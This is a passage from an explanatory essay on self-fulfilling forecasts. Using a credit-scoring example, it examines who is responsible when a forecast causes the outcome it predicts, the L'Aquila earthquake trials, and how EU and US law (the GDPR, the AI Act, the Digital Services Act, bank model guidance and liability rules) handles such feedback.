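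King and Mertens trace this gap to what they call a process mistake, treating something as fixed when one's own activity can change it. The firm's analysts try to discover the borrower's risk and the loan department plans around it. Both treat the risk as a given fact, so neither has considered how to justify a default that it might be helping to cause.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to a result, as when a bridge collapses after small mistakes by its designer, builder and inspector. But each of them knew that their work affected whether the bridge would stand, and a full record of who did what would do much to settle who should answer for the collapse. A full record of the loan would show that the analysts predicted carefully and the lender followed its usual rule, and it would still be unclear who should answer for the outcome. The same problem can arise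 within a single bank if its analysts and its loan department never discuss how prices affect default.

Some management advice makes it harder for forecasters to learn what their forecasts cause. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends separating statisticians and software developers from the managers who use their results. In the article's example, a company's analysts forecast staffing needs, and managers saw only a simple display of those needs and the actions to take. If a forecast of high absence led a manager to schedule more overtime, and exhausted workers then called in sick, the analysts would probably never find out.

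Some performative forecasts involve no process mistake. Doctors who predict a poor outcome for a coma patient know that the forecast may lead them to withdraw life support, so they expect to justify that decision. Sometimes one person exploits the effect while everyone else overlooks it. That person is clearly accountable, but a forecast that comes true gives nobody else a reason to ask questions.

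### Four grounds for holding someone responsible

The borrower in the earlier lending example has a 10% chance of default at 26% interest and a 16% chance at 35%. Suppose a scoring firm estimates her chance of default at 16%, the lender's software therefore sets her interest rate at 35%, and she defaults.

If responsibility belongs to whoever caused the default, the firm and the lender may both be responsible, since a different score or cut-off would have given her the lower rate, though she might have defaulted anyway. Among 1,000 such borrowers, 160 default at the high rate, and about 100 of them would also have defaulted at the low one. The chance that the higher rate made the difference in any one of the 160 cases is 60/160, or 37.5%. A judge who asked whether the higher rate more likely than not made the difference would say no in every case, although it caused 60 of the defaults. If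 borrowers respond as weakly as they did in the Mexican experiment, the chance is only about 5%. Assigning responsibility by causation would also include people whom nobody would blame, such as an employer who had to lay her off.

What each party could foresee is a better guide to blame. The firm knows that lenders set prices by its scores, and the lender knows that higher payments are harder to make. Both could foresee additional defaults, though not hers in particular. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that developers who notice such effects at all usually do so while monitoring a model in use, after it may have done harm. They want developers to estimate the effects before deployment, but acknowledge that a profit-seeking firm could use the same knowledge to exploit people.

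If responsibility rests on foresight, firms benefit from not studying the effects of their scores, because they can then truthfully claim that they foresaw none. The test therefore has to be what a competent firm would have foreseen. Some philosophers have argued that people's reactions to research are too unpredictable for such a test. The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, agrees with Marion Godman and Caterina Marchionni that such claims are exaggerated.

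If responsibility follows control, it falls mainly on the lender, which set both the interest rates and the cut-off and could have charged her 26% whatever her score. The lender is therefore the right party to change the practice. But it can't control the accuracy of a score it buys, and the firm has some control over how lenders use its scores, through its contracts and the form in which it supplies them. Perhaps nobody controls the whole effect. If insurers, landlords and employers all consult the same score, each controls only a small part of what happens to her.

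Profit is easier to trace, but here nobody profits from the high rate. The lender expects to get back the same amount at either rate, and the firm earns the same fee for any score. A rule that held only those who profit responsible would excuse both the lender and the firm. In other cases it would hold people responsible who did nothing wrong, such as members of a pension fund that owns shares in the lender. Profit is still a fair basis for deciding who pays for monitoring, because a business that earns money from forecasts can treat checking them as one of its costs.

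So the lender should change its prices, and the firm shares the blame if it could have foreseen the effect but gave no warning. Compensation can be partial. If the lender paid each of the 160 defaulters 37.5% of her loss, some would get too much and others too little, but the total would be about right.

### Whether a forecaster should choose by consequences

The scoring firm may understand all this and still not know whether to rate the borrower at 10% or 16%, because either score would be accurate once the lender acted on it.

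Fybish and Susnjak describe two views that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi has set out. On the mitigation view, the forecaster should counteract her influence by modelling how people will respond and adjusting the forecast accordingly. On the appraisal view, the influence can be good, and people should consider it when they evaluate the forecast. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because mitigation may give up real benefits and appraisal may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility.

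Mitigation doesn't settle the borrower's case, because adjusting for the lender's response could lead to either score. A firm that cares only about accuracy still has to choose between them. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, a 2024 paper, also concludes that aiming only for accuracy is not neutral and can harm the people whose behaviour the model predicts.

Van Basshuysen (2023) defends the appraisal view in *Austinian model evaluation*, which treats the use of some models as an act. The philosopher J. L. Austin, who introduced the idea of performative utterances, observed that an apology can succeed or fail but isn't true or false. Economists use models in a similar way when they design an auction. They want to set rules that lead bidders to behave as the model describes, so the natural question is whether the auction achieved its aim.

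An accuracy record can't establish who is responsible for an outcome. In one of van Basshuysen's invented cases, advisers recommend paying people to get vaccinated, and uptake reaches the level they predicted. They correctly explain that people responded to the payments. But the payments displaced people's concern for others, and just as many would have got vaccinated without the policy the advisers recommended.

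Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". In their view, models should help officials and the public weigh the costs of a policy against its benefits. They argue that scientists who build a model to push people towards a result have decided which result is worth having, without the authority to do so. Such scientists also corrupt the evidence. For example, an epidemiologist who publicises an unlikely worst case to keep people at home leads them to overestimate what staying at home will achieve.

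Van Basshuysen replies that the wrong in such a case is deception. Scientists who hope more people will get vaccinated can publish a truthful model of how the risk of infection falls as vaccination rises, and the model will help readers judge their own risk. If the scientists exaggerate the danger to raise uptake, they impose their values on the public, even if people end up healthier.

Khosrowi has proposed a safeguard called orthogonality, which requires modellers to make the same choices whatever they think of the social results. Ortmann (2025) objects in *Performative Paternalism* that this could lead scientists to ignore effects they can foresee, and that putting accuracy ahead of those effects is itself a value judgment. Once a forecast is affecting people, the forecaster can keep using it, replace it or say nothing, and each option affects what happens next. If the scoring firm withdrew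 its score, for example, the lender might refuse the borrower. Ortmann concludes that the forecaster then cannot avoid deciding on other people's behalf, and that at least one of the options must be justified.

That argument doesn't justify deciding in secret. Ortmann thinks disclosure is sometimes impractical, for instance in the short summary of a climate report. A scoring firm has no such excuse, because it can tell the lender and its regulator that two scores would be accurate and explain why it chose one. If it secretly lowered scores to protect borrowers, it would commit all four wrongs that Ortmann identifies in using forecasts to steer people. It would hide what it was doing, take over a decision that belonged to others, misrepresent the risk and impose its own idea of a good result.

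Winsberg and Harvard prefer that scientists give conditional forecasts and leave the decision to others. This works well for the borrower, since the lender then has to justify the rate it picks, but less well when many people react at once. In Ortmann's example, an economist correctly warns that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money, and the warning makes customers so anxious that 5% is enough. A forecaster in that position can't leave the decision to a single user, so she should choose among accurate forecasts by a rule she published beforehand.

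A forecast's quality also affects how much influence it deserves. Van Basshuysen's example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to negative growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts before Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. The complaint is that the paper had more influence than its quality warranted, and more reliable research might have changed policy just as much. A credit score raises the same concern if employers use it in hiring without evidence that it predicts job performance.

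### Judging by results or by procedure

An overseer can hold a forecaster to account for how her forecasts turned out or for how she made them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared these approaches. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their methods, both or neither.

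Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who weren't. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their methods were better at sharing knowledge, which made others more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the methods group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

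This is good evidence for judging forecasters by results when their forecasts don't affect events, as a volunteer's forecast of world politics almost never does. It doesn't support judging them that way when their forecasts change the outcome. For example, the traffic forecaster had a terrible Brier score because the warnings prevented jams, and the firm that rated the borrower at 16% would have a perfect calibration record.

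Judging forecasters by procedure avoids that problem, but they can follow every approved step and still be wrong. The police force whose software produced random hotspots might have passed a review of its methods if the review had not required testing the software after each update.

An overseer should judge by results where a comparison can separate the forecast's accuracy from its effect, and by procedure elsewhere. If the lender gives a random half of its high-scoring borrowers the low rate, the overseer can hold it accountable for the extra defaults in the other half, and the scoring firm for its forecast at each rate. Most coma patients allow no such comparison, so a reviewer has to check whether the doctors used several tests and recorded their reasons. Surprising results still help the overseer decide which cases to investigate, but self-fulfilling forecasts produce no surprises, so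 the overseer should also investigate a random sample of forecasts that came true.

### The L'Aquila earthquake trials

An Italian court convicted seven people of manslaughter over a reassurance given before an earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy. In early 2009, a series of small tremors alarmed the city's residents. On 31 March, experts met there as part of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the national civil protection department. In a television interview before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

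The reassurance could affect how many people were indoors when the earthquake struck, though not the earthquake itself. Prosecutors argued that some residents who would normally have gone outside after a tremor stayed in because of what they had heard. They did not charge anyone with failing to predict the earthquake.

In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, found De Bernardinis and six scientists guilty of multiple manslaughter and bodily harm, as IBTimes UK reported. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. According to Physics World, Billi called their guilt "particularly high" in his 943 pages of reasons and faulted them for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by the head of civil protection.

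In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It cleared him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The split suggests that the judges considered for each victim whether the reassurance had kept them indoors. This is hard to prove, but relatives could at least describe what a victim had done after earlier tremors, whereas nobody can give comparable evidence that a particular borrower would have repaid at a lower rate.

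The defence argued that De Bernardinis and the other officials at the meeting were responsible for informing the public. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the prosecutor, Romolo Como, replied that the scientists were "an official commission" and not "four mates in a bar". Como pointed out that one of them had asked the others what they thought of the idea that the tremors were discharging energy, and that none had replied.

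Italy's highest court upheld the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). INGV, Italy's geophysics institute, summarises the conclusion about the scientists as a finding that the crime did not exist. But the highest court reviews only the legal basis of a judgment, as Eos had explained after the appeal, so it did not re-examine what caused the deaths.

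In the end, criminal guilt fell on the official who reassured the public. That seems right, since De Bernardinis chose the message and gave the interview before he heard the experts' discussion. Como still had a point about the silence at the meeting. An expert who hears a doubtful claim and knows that officials may repeat it to frightened people should correct it, even if failing to do so isn't manslaughter.

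In a later civil case, judges put the responsibility on some of the victims. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported that a court in L'Aquila had upheld a 2022 decision clearing the prime minister's office of blame for the deaths of seven students. The court also ordered the students' relatives to pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs. According to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, the judges attributed the deaths to the students' own decisions and not to the commission's reassuring messages. If the students stayed indoors because of those messages, the ruling is hard to defend. Officials reassure people so that they will worry less, and can't reasonably call them reckless for worrying less. The ruling would be easier to accept if the evidence showed that the students hadn't relied on the messages.

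### Duties for developers, users and overseers

*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that performative systems, whose predictions affect what they predict, create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) applies a similar argument to software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and may cause some of them to reoffend. In medicine, *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in which hospitals and suppliers don't always settle who must validate, monitor and correct an AI system.

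Several proposals fit together into a workable division of duties.

| Who | Duty | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Answer for the quality of the forecast, and try to anticipate and avoid serious harm from its effects | van Basshuysen |
| Developer | Estimate those effects before deployment | Mendler-Dünner and colleagues |
| Developer and user | Coordinate, and make someone responsible for the whole process from forecast to outcome | King and Mertens |
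| User | Monitor outcomes, investigate incidents, and offer explanations and redress | Agyei, for clinical AI; giving these duties to the user is an adaptation |
| Whoever deploys the model | Match the level of human or algorithmic intervention to the strength of the forecast's influence and the harm it could do | Fybish and Susnjak |
| Overseer and other institutions | Prevent forecasts from gaining more influence than their quality warrants | van Basshuysen |

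King and Mertens's proposal does the most to close the gap in responsibility, because it assigns someone to examine how the score and the price together affected the outcome. In lending, that person should probably work for the lender, which sets the price and sees who repays. A small credit union may make too few loans to measure the effect, so the scoring firm should pool its customers' records and share the results.

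Van Basshuysen argues that a forecaster has limited responsibility for how much influence a forecast gains, because that also depends on who hears it, who believes it and how much it matters to them. Epidemiologists could hardly have foreseen the sudden demand for their forecasts in early 2020. But a forecaster who exaggerates her certainty to get attention is partly responsible, as is a firm that advertises its credit score to landlords and employers. If they all adopt the score, the overseer may be the only party able to see its overall effect on a borrower's life.

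## What the law requires

In the lending example, a borrower pays 35% interest because a scoring firm put her chance of default at 16%. If she lives in the EU, she can probably demand an explanation of that score, and from December 2027 the firm will have to monitor how well its system performs. But as of December 2026, none of the main EU or US rules on credit scoring expressly requires anyone to measure how much that rate raised her chance of default.

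### Who makes the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A scoring firm could try to avoid the restriction by arguing that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this when a woman known in the case as OQ asked about her data after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

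The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, holding that producing a score is itself a decision when lenders draw strongly on it. The restriction applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the judges thought the word broad enough to include a calculated probability. They found the effect significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too poor.

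The judges also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would then have made no decision, so OQ could not demand that it explain the logic behind the score. The bank would have to explain it to her, but it generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, it is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it. Such a law must require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors, and it must let people put their case to a human and challenge the result. The German court doubted that Germany had such a law, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

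This removes the scoring firm's easiest excuse, but only where lenders rely heavily on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took the finding about near-automatic refusals from the German court. If loan officers often overrode the score, producing it might not count as a decision. A firm's legal duties therefore depend partly on what its customers do, which it may not know. The case concerned a refusal, so the judges didn't have to decide whether raising someone's interest rate from 26% to 35% also affects her significantly, though it probably does.

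The ruling depends on how the score affects the lender, and it doesn't require anyone to find out how the lender's decision then affects the borrower. The duty to minimise errors is unlikely to help, because a self-fulfilling score doesn't look like an error.

### What an explanation would reveal

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

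In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm objects that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

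Suppose the firm in the lending example follows this advice. It tells the borrower that her score is 16% because she missed two payments last year, and that it would have been 10% if she had missed none. This explains how her data affect her score, but it doesn't tell her that, even with the two missed payments, her chance of default would have been 10% if the lender had charged her 26% interest. To show that, the explanation would have to keep her data the same and change the interest rate.

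Under the GDPR, people can ask about the "envisaged consequences" of an automated decision as well as its logic, and official guidelines recommend "real, tangible examples". The borrower could argue that a higher chance of default is one of these consequences. The CJEU mentioned this part of the right but did not interpret it, because the Austrian court hadn't asked about it. Even if the borrower won, the firm could disclose only what it knew, and nothing in the ruling requires it to run an experiment to measure the effect.

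US law gives people who are refused credit a limited right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must state its main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just cite a poor score. But the rule's official commentary lets the lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against her.

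A borrower who accepts a loan on worse terms than she requested generally has no right to reasons under this rule, because she has accepted a counteroffer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act usually requires the lender to tell her that her credit report led to worse terms, or to give her a credit score with some general information about it. The lender does not have to explain in either notice how the loan's price may affect her chance of repaying. US law therefore requires the fullest reasons when a lender refuses a loan, although a score can cause a default only if the lender grants the loan.

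### Accuracy and feedback under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a credit agency's system counts as high-risk even if other companies use the scores, whether for loans or for access to housing, healthcare or phone contracts. Its examples also include systems that rank applications for unemployment support, so a forecast that an employment service uses to allocate help may be covered. The list of high-risk uses does not include a shop's demand forecast or a central bank's inflation forecast.

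These duties don't yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly beforehand to postpone them, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that month, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

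The table applies four of the duties to the borrower in the lending example.

| Duty | What it might reveal about her score |
|---|---|
| Developer declares the system's accuracy | Borrowers like her default 16% of the time at the high rate, so the score looks right |
| Developer limits feedback loops in a system that keeps learning | New data keep confirming the 16%, if someone asks why |
| Developer monitors performance after release | Nothing, unless it compares similar borrowers who paid different rates |
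| Lender assesses the impact on fundamental rights before use | High rates could cause defaults, if the lender thinks of it |

The second duty comes closest to addressing the problem. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also deal with any feedback loops that remain.

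This clause does not cover a credit model that stays fixed after release, even though its scores can still cause defaults. A system may also not count as one that "continues to learn" if the developer retrains it once a year and releases the result as a new version. The clause also concerns biased outputs, and a self-fulfilling score may be perfectly calibrated.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, where new data differ from the data a model learned from. Another cause is a hospital switching to a new X-ray machine that produces images in a different format. Developers normally worry about such shifts because they make a model less reliable, but a developer who watches only for falling accuracy would miss a self-fulfilling score.

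The monitoring duty has a similar weakness. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, partly from the businesses that use it, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include accuracy but don't explicitly include the effect of a score on repayment, so a firm could plausibly comply by comparing scores with defaults.

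The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The guidance would be a good place to ask for the records an auditor needs, such as the rate each borrower paid and whether it was set partly at random. Financial institutions that provide such systems will be able to build the monitoring into procedures they already follow under financial law, if the protection is equivalent. If those procedures only compare forecasts with outcomes, the monitoring could also be limited to that comparison.

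The fundamental rights assessment is different because it is about harm to people. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires anyone who evaluates creditworthiness with a high-risk system to complete one before using the system. One could reasonably expect a lender to consider whether its prices will push some borrowers into default. But at that stage the lender can only predict the effect, and the Act doesn't require it to run a trial later to check the prediction.

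The European Commission also leaves some of the most informative software out of the high-risk category. Its examples include simulations of how customers respond to a price change, if they are separate from the credit assessment, and systems that only monitor existing loans for signs of distress. It is reasonable not to burden banks for studying these questions, but the Act therefore regulates the credit score closely while letting banks decide whether to study the price's effects.

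### Risk assessments for recommender systems

Recommender systems that choose videos generally aren't high-risk under the AI Act. The main EU law on them is the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being. The companies must consider the design of their recommender systems in the assessment, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit every year.

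This duty comes closer than the credit rules to requiring a forecaster to study its effect on people. If a platform's feed keeps people awake at night, the platform has to consider the harm to their health, and it can't meet the duty by showing that it predicts clicks accurately.

The law doesn't require a particular method. A platform can draw on surveys, expert opinion and its own usage data without comparing people who received different feeds. It also has to look only for certain kinds of harm. A feed that slowly turned a documentary viewer into a horror fan might not count as a systemic risk, even if she would have preferred to keep her old tastes.

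Two other provisions could help outsiders investigate. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. People who choose that version would be a poor substitute for a holdout group, but their behaviour might suggest what to test. Approved researchers can request a platform's data to study systemic risks. The data could be very useful if the platform has already varied its rankings at random, but the provision doesn't entitle researchers to demand a new experiment.

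### Model risk at banks

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the change also removed 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

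The new guidance describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened and considers adjusting the model if the two keep diverging. The guidance also notes that managers may question a model's assumptions, "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". When a score is self-fulfilling, it doesn't diverge from what happened, so managers see no unexpected outcomes that would prompt them to question the model.

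Other parts of the guidance are more useful. It warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. It also recommends that independent experts challenge models, and that banks check the models they buy even if the seller keeps the code secret. Such an expert could ask whether the interest rates based on a score are causing defaults, and a lender that followed the advice could hardly disclaim responsibility for the score.

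But the guidance doesn't tell anyone to ask that question. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples, such as errors in financial statements, are mainly problems for the bank. In the lending example, the extra defaults at the higher rate cost the lender nothing overall.

The guidance isn't binding either. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

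### Compensation for a refused loan or lost income

The EU's new Product Liability Directive might seem to offer the borrower compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

However, the Directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely economic loss isn't enough for a claim, so people can't get compensation for a refused loan, a higher interest rate, or wages lost because an employer turned them down over their credit score.

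People can claim for lost income if it results from an injury. Suppose a company sells a hospital a model that forecasts which patients will do badly, and doctors withhold a treatment from a patient because of her forecast. She survives but can no longer work, and the treatment would have helped her. She could claim for her lost earnings as well as the injury itself if the software was defective.

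A patient might be able to show that a forecasting product was defective even if its forecasts were accurate. The legal test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. It is easy to foresee that a doctor might withhold treatment after the product predicts a poor outcome. The patient might therefore be able to base a claim on how the forecast affected her treatment, although the test doesn't require the manufacturer to have measured that effect. She would normally have to prove that the defect caused her injury. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume that it did once she shows that this is likely.

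The GDPR is more promising for claims of economic loss. It entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of its rules, and the CJEU listed compensation among the rights that access to one's data helps protect. For example, if a scoring firm made an automated decision without a legal basis and a borrower was refused credit as a result, she could claim her financial losses from the refusal. The firm might reply that a lawful process would have led to the same refusal.

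A borrower who defaulted after receiving an expensive loan would have a harder case. In the lending example, she would be unable to show that the higher rate more likely than not caused her default, even if an experiment had measured the rate's effect precisely.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The borrower would still have had to prove that the output led to her loss, which is the harder step when the output is a forecast of that loss.

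### Rating agencies and the Australian councils

Under the EU's regulation on credit rating agencies, companies and investors can seek damages if an agency broke certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affected a rating. If the breach led to a downgrade, for example, a firm might claim the extra interest it paid as a result. The regulation does not cover consumer credit scores.

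To win damages, the firm would have to show that the agency broke a rule, and the agency may not have broken one even if its downgrade was self-fulfilling. An agency that followed every rule could issue the tougher of Manso's two accurate ratings and owe nothing, even though the softer rating would have kept the firm in business. The right to damages doesn't require the agency to measure how its ratings affect the risk of default.

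In Australia, local councils successfully sued a rating agency under more general law. In 2006, Standard & Poor's gave its highest rating, AAA, to complex notes created by the bank ABN AMRO. The councils bought the notes through a financial services company and lost most of the money they invested in the financial crisis. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia found the agency, the bank and the company liable. The judge, Jayne Jagot, concluded that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. Standard & Poor's had relied on the bank's figure for how much certain market prices varied instead of calculating its own, and the bank's figure was far too low. In *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), an appeal court upheld the findings against the agency and the bank.

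The court examined how the agency had reached its forecast and whether the councils had relied on it. The rating harmed the councils by leading them to buy the notes. The notes failed because of movements in credit markets, so the court didn't need to ask whether the rating had changed their chance of failing.

The borrower with the 16% score would find it harder to win a similar case. The collapse of the councils' top-rated notes was a good reason to look for mistakes in the agency's work. But if the borrower sued the scoring firm after defaulting, her default would seem to support its forecast.
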